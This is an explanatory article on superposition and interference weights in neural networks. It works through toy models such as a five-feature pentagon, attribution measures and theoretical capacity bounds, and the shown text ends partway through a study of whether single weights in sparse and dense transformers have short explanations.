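# Superposition and the search for an interpretable basis for neural network weights

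## What it means to read a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually until the function does its task well. The weights then stay fixed, and together with the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) they determine the output for every possible input. The weights and architecture therefore completely describe what the network computes, but in large networks nobody can say what most individual weights are for.

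Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. Much of the work studies activations, the intermediate values computed while the network processes a particular input. Some of it studies the weights themselves, which are hard to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network seems to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions to hold them in, so each weight takes part in many unrelated computations. If that is right, single stored numbers are probably the wrong units to read, and the question is whether better ones exist. The weight basis is the ordinary set of coordinates, in which each unit is one stored number. An interpretable parameter basis would be a different set of directions in the space of all parameters that add up to the same weights, each with a role that a person can state.

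### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function:

$$y = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of such layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. Each entry of $y$ is the activation of one neuron, and the weight $W_{ij}$ sets how strongly input $j$ raises or lowers the activation of neuron $i$. In a dense network, nearly all the entries of $W$ are nonzero, so every neuron depends at least a little on nearly every input. In a weight-sparse network, training has set most of the entries to exactly zero.

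Modern language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers of two kinds. Attention layers consist of several heads working in parallel, which move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each position separately, with a wide row of neurons between two weight matrices. Both kinds add their output to a running total $h$ instead of replacing it:

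$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$$

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. The channel is narrow, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

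Because layers only add to the residual stream, multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. These products are called virtual weights. The same multiplication works between two particular directions, and a virtual weight in this narrower sense is the effective connection between two things the network represents.

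At the top of the stack a last matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a probability for each possible next token. The usual score for such predictions is cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one quarter costs about 1.39, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. KL divergence compares two sets of predictions with each other instead of with the text:

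$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is zero only when they agree on every token. This matters when someone alters a network to test an explanation of it. The altered network can get worse on some tokens and better on others and still have the same average loss, but every such change adds to its KL divergence from the original.

### What would count as a reading

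Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's variables. A line such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. Similarly, a weight has meaning only if the activations on either side of it do. When they do, one can interpret each parameter on its own, as a link between two features. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, which can be strong or weak). Olah concedes that a satisfying definition is hard to find. One candidate is whatever a network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough of them.

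To read a weight successfully, one must name what it connects and predict how changing it would change the output. The simplest example is a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues use as a warm-up. It has an embedding matrix $W_E$ that turns the current token into a vector and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ that turns the vector into predictions. The product $W_U W_E$ has one entry for every pair of tokens, and at best it approximates how likely the second is to follow the first. A larger entry for "Barack" and "Obama" means more confidence in "Obama" after "Barack". This entry is easy to interpret because it connects two tokens, whose meanings are known beforehand, whereas most weights in a real network connect things that nobody has labelled.

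The main argument for studying weights instead of just activations is coverage. Activations exist only for inputs that someone has tried, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, so only a tiny fraction can ever be tried. A programmer studying an unfamiliar program has the same problem and gets around it by reading the code, which is finite and covers every case. Olah hopes that weights can be read in the same way. This would matter most for negative claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has some capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

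Considering only realistic inputs, rather than every conceivable one, still leaves far too many variations, since some arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. Olah reports having once been quite invested in this idea. It seems harder to dismiss the worry that researchers usually learn what a feature represents by looking at inputs that activate it. Even if the connection between two features holds for all inputs, the features' labels are based only on the inputs that someone examined.

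### Rotation, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A weight might be unreadable for several reasons, which people often conflate even though they call for different remedies.

The most basic problem is that the coordinates may be arbitrary. In the transformer with no layers, we can multiply every token's vector by an invertible matrix $M$ and multiply the unembedding by $M^{-1}$ to undo it. This can change nearly every stored number while leaving the predictions exactly the same. We could read the product $W_U W_E$ because it stays the same under this change, unlike the individual entries of $W_U$ and $W_E$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings and says that such a space has no privileged basis. The same is true of the residual stream, which can be rotated, along with all the matrices that read from it or write to it,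 without changing the model's behavior.

Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, an MLP layer's neurons form a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and a rotation just before it would change the result. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. An entry of $W_1$ therefore connects a neuron, which might mean something, to a coordinate of the residual stream, which in theory does not. The whole row is a better unit to read, since it specifies a direction in the stream. An attention head has no privileged basis inside it. $W_V$ and $W_O$, which carry information through the head, affect the output only through their product, so a single entry of $W_V$ connects two arbitrary coordinates.

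In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) start from evidence that the coordinates of the residual stream in trained transformers are not arbitrary, although in theory they should be. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales updates coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate that stands out for this reason does not necessarily represent anything.

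Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may not correspond to a single feature. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on the neuron's activation influence the model's behaviour for each feature. Under either definition, polysemanticity is an observed property of a neuron and doesn't explain how the neuron came to have it.

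A space with $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues set it out, networks assign features to more than $m$ of these nearly perpendicular directions. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. If each feature is rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so the benefit of representing more features can outweigh the interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover the value of each feature to within a stated error.

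Superposition therefore makes individual weights hard to interpret. Suppose one neuron helps represent five features and a neuron in the next layer helps represent four. The weight between them then contributes to twenty feature-to-feature connections, and its value is a compromise among them. Some virtual weights between features will also be interference weights, which exist only because the features share dimensions and serve no purpose in the computation.

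When a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons can also arise in several ways without superposition. In the cleanest example, from Shi and colleagues, two features start on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features with a strength of about 0.71, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back fully recovers both features. A computation can also favour such a mixture. Since $xy = \frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, a network that has to multiply two numbers may well use neurons that respond to their sum and their difference. All of these neurons will respond to both $x$ and $y$ when each is tested separately.

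Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity*, argue that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Before training, the weights are random, and each feature happens to line up best with some neuron. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features line up best with the same neuron with probability $1/m$, so there are $n(n-1)/2m$ collisions on average. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight. Training then separates some of the colliding pairs and entrenches others. The argument presumably weakens when features often occur together, because a shared neuron then causes errors that training can correct.

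Some of the apparent mixing in language models may come from ambiguous words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) examines neurons that respond to both senses of a word such as "bank". Standard metrics count all of these neurons as superposition, but most encode only the word form, which is a single feature, and only a small remainder looks like genuine compression. These results don't refute superposition, which toy networks undoubtedly exhibit, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

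If the features are perpendicular but not aligned with the axes, a rotation can align them all, and $m$ units are enough. Under superposition no rotation can do that, and a reader needs more units than there are dimensions.

### Tests for a better set of units

Such an oversized set is a basis only in a loose sense. In linear algebra, a basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, and each vector can be written as a combination of them in exactly one way. With more directions, the combination is no longer unique. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other sum to zero, so the first vector alone equals twice the first plus the other two. The usual criterion for choosing among combinations is sparsity, a preference for the one that uses the fewest directions. Sparse dictionaries apply this idea to activations. They are learned sets of many directions,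 a few of which are combined to reconstruct each activation.

A network's weights can be split into parameter components, which are learned vectors in parameter space that sum to the weights. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row. It detects one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. A 100-by-100 matrix can always be written as a sum of at most 100 subcomponents, but a network in superposition might use that matrix for several hundred operations, and someone interpreting the network would want a separate subcomponent for each.

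Different kinds of evidence support different claims about such units. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" up to "the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to", and they warn that the levels do not form a chain in which each implies the next. For a proposed way of carving up weights, the tests that matter most are these:

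- The units should reproduce the weights. If they only reproduce the output on average, the network may be getting there by another route. A description is faithful when it matches what the original network computes along the way as well.
- Only a few of them should matter on any one input. Otherwise the reader has to hold all of them in mind at once, which is no better than the raw weights.
- Someone should be able to describe each unit, and the description should hold up on inputs that its author has not seen. This is easier to pass than it sounds. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.
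- The description should survive ablation, which means setting a unit to zero, or part of the way there, and measuring how the output changes. A good label does not guarantee a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues, whose results the same survey reports, found individual neurons that detect French text. Removing one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.
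- The answer should be unique, or nearly so. Any set of weights splits into a sum in endlessly many ways (two identical halves, for a start), so adding up correctly is weak evidence by itself. When Braun and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries purely to preserve a model's output distribution, different random seeds gave different directions, as Shi and colleagues recount, and the computation took different routes through the network.

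## Toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, which makes it hard to check a claim that some weight connects two of them. Toy networks avoid this problem, since whoever builds one also chooses its features. The standard example comes from Elhage and colleagues. Their network receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, squeezes it into $m$ hidden dimensions and tries to restore the original list:

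$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. The transpose $W^T$ reads each feature back by projecting the hidden vector $h$ onto that direction. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

Without the final ReLU, the network is linear and does not use superposition. It stores only the $m$ most important features, much as principal component analysis would, because the error from overlapping directions always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With the ReLU, the network does the same if every feature is always active. As features become rarer, it starts to store extra ones, first in pairs that point in opposite directions and then in more complex arrangements. For example, five equally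 important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon.

### A pentagon worked by hand

Let five unit vectors point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The network then stores ten numbers:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0 & 0.951 & 0.588 & -0.588 & -0.951 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output depends on these numbers only through the product $U = W^T W$, whose entry $U_{ij}$ gives the effect of input feature $j$ on output feature $i$. In the terms of the previous section, the entries of $U$ are virtual weights. For unit vectors each entry is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so neighbours on the pentagon get $\cos 72° = 0.309$ and the others get $\cos 144° = -0.809$:

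$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now set every bias to $-0.309$, just enough to cancel the effect of one active neighbour. With features either absent or at full strength, the outputs are:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
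|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, the network recovers it without activating any other output, though the bias shrinks it to 0.691. The outputs for its two neighbours are exactly zero, and the ReLU removes the large negative values at the other two. When two neighbouring features are active, the network recovers both exactly, because each adds 0.309 to the other's output, which happens to cancel the bias.

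When features 2 and 5, which are not neighbours, are both present, the network misses both and outputs feature 1, which is absent. Features 2 and 5 each lower the other's output by 0.809, leaving 0.191, which the bias then pushes below zero. Together they raise output 1, which lies between them on the pentagon, to 0.618 before the bias and 0.309 after it. The hidden vector is $(0.618, 0)$, the same vector that feature 1 alone would produce at a strength of 0.618, so no method of decoding it could tell the two cases apart.

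Five of the ten possible pairs fail like this. The arrangement is still worthwhile when features are rare. If each is active 5% of the time, more than one is active on only about 2.3% of inputs. A network that gave two features a dimension each would fail to represent the other three every time they occurred.

The bias subtracts a constant, so it does more damage to weak features than to strong ones, and a feature with a value below 0.309 disappears. Lengthening all five vectors by about 20% and lowering the bias to $-0.447$ brings a lone feature at full strength back to exactly 1, although values below 0.309 still vanish. Elhage and colleagues saw trained networks make this kind of adjustment, which is why their pentagons do not sit on the unit circle. They also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

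$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the column for feature $i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the denominator is $1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension and the five together use both available dimensions. In larger networks with identical features, these fractions also cluster at simple values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which correspond to opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect this regular pattern is at least partly an accident of the toy set-up.

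*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap between directions as the harmful kind because it produces false activations. This fits inputs with one active feature, where the ReLU removes the effect of negative overlap. But it seems to understate the harm of negative overlap when two features are active, because the $-0.809$ entries wipe out features 2 and 5.

The ten stored numbers have no meaning of their own. Rotating the hidden plane by 30 degrees replaces $W$ with $OW$, where $O$ is the rotation matrix. The first column changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.866, 0.5)$, and the upper entry of the second column changes from $0.309$ to $-0.208$, so even its sign is arbitrary. But $U$ does not change, because $(OW)^T(OW) = W^T O^T O W = W^T W$.

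Moving from $W$ to $U$ therefore solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates, because every row and column of $U$ has a known label. But $U$ is still a misleading description of the task. Copying five features requires only five ones and twenty zeros. $U$ has the five ones, but in place of the zeros it has ten entries of 0.309 and ten of $-0.809$.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

The original work used this network to study how features share dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterprets it as a very small computation, copying each feature, that the network has to perform in compressed form. Multiplying out the connections between features therefore gives a matrix full of interference, even for someone who has found all the right features.

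One of their two definitions compares the observed matrix with an ideal one:

$$U = U^{\text{ideal}} + U^{\text{interference}}$$

The ideal weights are those that training would produce if it could adjust every connection between features directly, without a narrow layer between them. For the pentagon, these are five ones on the diagonal and twenty zeros elsewhere. By this definition, a real weight can also include interference. In the version with longer vectors, the diagonal entries are about 1.45, so the 0.45 above the ideal value of 1 is interference.

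The alternative is to ablate one virtual weight at a time and record the change in loss:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{with } U_{ij} \text{ set to zero}) - L(\text{unchanged})$$

Removing a real weight makes the network worse, so its $\Delta L$ is clearly positive, whereas removing an interference weight has no effect or improves the network.

These two definitions classify the pentagon's off-diagonal entries slightly differently. Comparison with the ideal counts all twenty as interference. Ablation splits them into two groups, at least for inputs with one or two features at full strength. Removing a $-0.809$ entry lowers the loss, because one of the two features in a failing pair then survives. Removing a 0.309 entry leaves the loss unchanged on balance. For example, zeroing the effect of feature 2 on output 1 removes the false output when features 2 and 5 are active, but it also brings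 back the shrinkage of output 1 when features 1 and 2 are active, and the two changes in squared error cancel.

Olah and colleagues then trained a larger copying network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time. Its $U$ has 100 diagonal entries that do the copying and 9,900 others. They stopped training early because a partly trained network looked more like what earlier work had found in a small language model. They also trained a second copy with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the sampled data. They then plotted each virtual weight in one network against its counterpart in the other. All the real weights were well above zero in both networks, while the interference weights were independent between the two. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still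 did not match.

Agreement between seeds can thus suggest that a weight is real, but interference can also match between seeds. This happened in some of the other set-ups that Olah and colleagues tried, where both networks found the same best arrangement. Correlated data could have a similar effect, because Elhage and colleagues found that correlations strongly influence which features share space, and two networks trained on the same text are exposed to the same correlations. The test also requires training the whole network twice.

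### When size does not separate them

In the copying network, one could simply ignore small weights. This would not work in general, and Olah and colleagues went looking for a toy network that has the difficulty they had already met in a language model, where real and interference weights overlap in size. It has to approximate a less trivial computation:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

There are 128 features, and $A$ connects them only within eight blocks of 16. Within a block about one entry in ten is nonzero, with a random value between 0 and 1, and every entry of $v$ is $-0.1$. The network has to do this through 16 dimensions, using separate matrices to compress and to read out:

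$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b), \qquad U = W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}$$

$U$ has 16,384 entries, computed from 4,096 stored weights, but only about 205 entries of $U$ correspond to nonzero entries of $A$. A tenth of those nonzero entries of $A$ are below 0.1. In the trained network, the entries of $U$ that correspond to these weak weights are the same size as much of the interference, so any threshold either discards real weights or keeps interference.

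It was hard to find a set-up that behaves like this. Olah and colleagues wanted the overlap to appear, the two seeds to give comparable but not identical networks, and all of it to survive training to convergence. They managed everything except the last. So the overlap is easy to demonstrate in a network that is still improving, and this toy model does not show that it would persist in a fully trained one. (Large language models are hardly trained to convergence either, so this may not matter much.)

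Correlations between features can also break the link between a weight's size and its importance. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features that were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. The network presumably concentrates its interference there because features that never occur together cannot disturb each other.

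### Cheap measures and a learned one

Both definitions could in principle separate real weights from interference in any network, but both require a great deal of computation because $n$ features have $n^2$ connections. Finding the ideal weights requires holding the whole $n \times n$ matrix in memory and optimising it over a lot of data. Ablation needs less memory, but it requires measuring the loss again for each of the $n^2$ weights. Olah and colleagues already train dictionaries with tens of millions of features for language models and worry that they will eventually need billions. Ten million features have $10^{14}$ connections, and a billion have $10^{18}$.

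They therefore tried four cheaper measures on the toy network, where they could check the answers. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the formulas, in which $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- The size of the weight, $U_{ij}$, on the assumption that big weights are more likely to be real.
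- Expected attribution, $\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[y'_i > 0]\,x_j\big]\,U_{ij}$. This is the average contribution that input $j$ makes to output $i$ while output $i$ is active, so a weight from a feature that hardly ever occurs gets a low score however large it is.
- Target-weighted attribution, $\frac{\mathbb{E}[y'_i\,x_j]}{\mathbb{E}[y'_i]}\,U_{ij}$, which gives more credit for contributing to an output when that output is strong.
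- Frequency, $\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[x_j > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[y'_i > 0]\big]$, or how often the two are active together. The weight itself plays no part in this one.

For the comparison, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They plotted precision (the share of selected weights that are real) against recall (the share of real weights that were selected). They argued that recall is the wrong goal, since missing one important weight is much worse than missing several trivial ones. They instead summed $\Delta L$ over the selected weights, and found the results much more promising on that measure. This sum assumes that the effects of separate ablations add up, which isn't always true. In the pentagon, the effect of one connection on an output often depends on whether another has pushed that output below zero.

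Arora and colleagues make this objection and test whole sets of weights together. Their method learns a score for every virtual weight. At each training step it draws a random budget $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring weights, shrinks the others, and adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss. Because the budget varies, the scores form a single ranking from which one can take the best ten weights or the best thousand.

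They rebuilt the network with 128 features in 16 dimensions but, unlike the original, froze $W_{\text{down}}$ and trained only $W_{\text{up}}$, because this reproduced the published behaviour most consistently. Both their method, Matryoshka attribution, and the existing Expected Gradients method did far better than the four low-compute measures. Expected Gradients estimates a component's importance by averaging the gradient of the loss at random points between the ablated and the intact network. Measured by total $\Delta L$ against precision, both methods were close to a perfect ranking. Expected Gradients was best at recovering the known connections in $A$, while Matryoshka attribution was best when they kept the top $k$ weights and set the rest to zero. For some values of $k$, the reduced matrix had a lower loss than the full network.

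That last result is less of a success than it sounds. The network can only produce matrices that fit through 16 dimensions, but a copy of $U$ with most entries deleted doesn't have that restriction. If the copy beats the network, it is probably a better approximation to $A$ than to what the network computes. By the standard of faithfulness in the previous section, a description that outperforms the network it describes has left something out. The method also still has to learn one score per virtual weight, which means 16,384 scores here and $10^{14}$ for ten million features.

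Olah and colleagues considered recovering the large matrix from the small one with compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. This would work only if the stored weights were a linear mixture of the real ones, which they doubt. Shi and colleagues regard separating interference from intended connections as an open problem, even for methods that decompose the weights directly.

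### Whether interference is only noise

Filtering makes sense only if a reader can do without what it removes. Olah and colleagues mostly think so. They grant that interference weights do connect features in the network, but argue that further training of the expanded matrix would remove them. They also note that if a feature is slightly impure, the loss can slightly favour keeping some of its interference. Further training might also change the features, or add connections that the compressed network did not implement even approximately.

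They ask readers to treat the note as early results that a colleague might mention at a lab meeting, and to put low confidence in its claims. They think one can probably ignore interference when studying whether a model is aligned (whether it has the aims its developers intended), but they are not fully convinced. Much depends on this, in their view, perhaps including whether anyone can analyse a whole model through its weights.

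Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, are the clearest reason for doubt. In the pentagon, an attacker can change output 1 by pushing all five inputs in proportion to the first row of $U$. A push of length 1 moves that output by $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$ before the ReLU, where 2.5 is also the number of features per dimension, compared with 1 in a network without interference. Elhage and colleagues attacked their trained networks with pushes a tenth as long as the average input and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the input.

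An attacker can also look for combinations like features 2 and 5, which *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes as activating features together that natural data never combines. Ordinary networks offer many opportunities for this because they have far more outputs than dimensions. ResNet-18 classifies images into 1,000 categories using 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B predicts more than 128,000 possible tokens using 4,096. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy networks and ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues had been more cautious about whether this holds in practice, since there are other good explanations that don't involve superposition.

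Even if superposition is only a partial cause, it weakens one of the main reasons for reading weights, which is that they can show how a network would behave on inputs nobody has tried. $\Delta L$ is an average over tested inputs, so if a connection matters only when two features are active together, and they never are in the data, its $\Delta L$ will be zero and the filter will discard it. The filtered weights may well describe ordinary behaviour accurately, but they would not support the claim that a network never does some particular thing.

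Another objection is that some interference is useful on ordinary inputs. Most toy networks have features that occur independently, unlike the features in real text. Suppose two features always occur together with equal strength, and a network stores both in the same direction in one dimension, each with weight 0.707. Every entry of $U$ is then 0.5. Each output gets half its value from its own feature and half from the other, so the total is correct. Setting either off-diagonal entry to zero would remove what looks like interference, but it would also halve an output.

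Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this happens with real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and restore these lists. The output for word $i$ is

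$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

and the sum over other words is the interference. If words occur independently, the sum is noise that the bias and the ReLU have to remove. If their occurrences follow a few common patterns, the sum rises and falls with $x_i$ itself and helps to reconstruct it. "December" contributes to "Christmas" in this way. The months form a circle in the hidden space, so when all twelve are present their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel and don't cause a false output.

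The word "Beatles" is a clearer example because it is too rare to get much space of its own. When it is the only active word, the network barely reconstructs it. In actual text, the network explains more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out samples that contain "Beatles". The bias and the ReLU are still needed to suppress the output when the context suggests the Beatles but the word is absent.

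Helpful interference was most common in networks with very few hidden dimensions and in those trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the size of $W$. To store $n$ features at full length and filter out the interference, the squared weights must total roughly $n$. A network that exploits shared patterns needs a total of only about $m$, the number of hidden dimensions. In one network with 800 hidden dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. The set-up is deliberately simple, using the same matrix to compress and restore the input, and nobody has worked out in general when one mechanism takes over from the other.

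The weight from "December" to "Christmas" is interference under one definition but not the other. The task is to copy words, so the ideal matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes this weight interference. But the network has too few dimensions to represent the ideal matrix, and within that limit the weight lowers the loss, so it is real by the ablation test. The ablation test seems to be the better guide to what the network does, but using it means accepting that some "real" weights record which words tend to occur together and correspond to no separate operation in the task.

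### How much computation fits

The networks above mostly store features and reconstruct them. Larger networks also have to compute new features from old ones, and theorists have worked out limits on how many they can compute. The usual test case is the AND of two features, which is on only when both features are on. One neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of $-1$ can compute a single AND exactly, so computing the AND of every pair of $m$ features this way takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons.

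*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a construction that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, with a bias that lets it respond only when at least two of them are active. A single neuron gives little information about any particular pair, but averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features approximates their AND. The error is small because few features are active at once, so most of those subsets contain no third active feature. About $m^{2/3}$ neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are in superposition. With extra layers to correct errors, a deep network of width $d$ can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$.

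They also prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features from a wide enough network with random weights. Because that network is untrained, finding a feature with a linear readout is poor evidence that a network uses it.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to prove an upper limit on how many features a network can compute with a given number of neurons. If a network has to put $m$ features into a chosen order, there are $m!$ possible orders, and each needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least $\log_2 m!$ bits. For 1,000 features this is about 8,500 bits. The same argument covers a chosen list of ANDs and, with more work, networks that sometimes make mistakes. In general, computing $m'$ features takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits of parameters, and $n$ neurons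 can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. Storing $m'$ features takes only about $\log m'$ dimensions, so the gap between storing and computing is exponential. The random subsets give more ANDs than the limit would seem to allow, but they don't break it because computing the AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to encode a choice.

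*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) calculates exact constants for a single layer that reads the AND of every pair from $m$ stored features, $k$ of them active. If $k$ grows much more slowly than $m$, the layer needs about $8k \log m$ dimensions to get every output right with high probability when the bias sits halfway between the values for one and two active features, but only $2k \log m$ with the best bias. The best bias sets the threshold above halfway to reduce false positives, because far more pairs have one active feature or none than have two.

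These results concern features that are either on or off, with few active at once, and most ignore constant factors, so we can't use them to calculate the number of features in a real model. They do suggest that interference is hard to avoid. A network near the limit of Adler and Shavit has about $m' \log m'$ bits to set roughly $m'^2$ virtual weights. That is enough to specify a few real connections for each feature, but far too few to set each of the other virtual weights to zero individually.

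## How many single weights have a short explanation: a test on four transformers

If language models rely on superposition as heavily as the toy networks do, most weights in a dense model take part in many unrelated connections, and few should have a short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, counted how many do. They start from a single weight and look for the inputs on which it matters, across the model's whole training distribution. Most work on circuits (sets of weights that together produce some behaviour) instead starts from one behaviour and doesn't examine what the same weights do on other text. While Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's work was still under way, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) reported in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the criterion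 was whether someone could write a small program that predicts when the weight matters.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers of four transformers. The first, which Gao and colleagues trained on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), has about 99% of its weights at zero. The next two come from Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). They share an architecture and a training set of simple English stories, but one has about 98% of its weights at zero and the other is dense. (The doubt in Drori's title concerns circuits cut out of a model by pruning, which the single-weight test does not use.) The fourth, Pythia-70m, is an ordinary dense language model with 70 million parameters. All the rates below are shares of nonzero weights, because a weight of zero needs no explanation.

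### From one weight to a score

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim first ablate a single weight by setting it to zero. They run the original and altered models over the same text and compute the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every position. They keep the positions that account for the top 90% of the total divergence and show them, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini writes a short Python function, called a predicate, that returns true or false for any position in a text. For example, a predicate might test whether the current token is a digit. They collect 100 candidate predicates for each weight.

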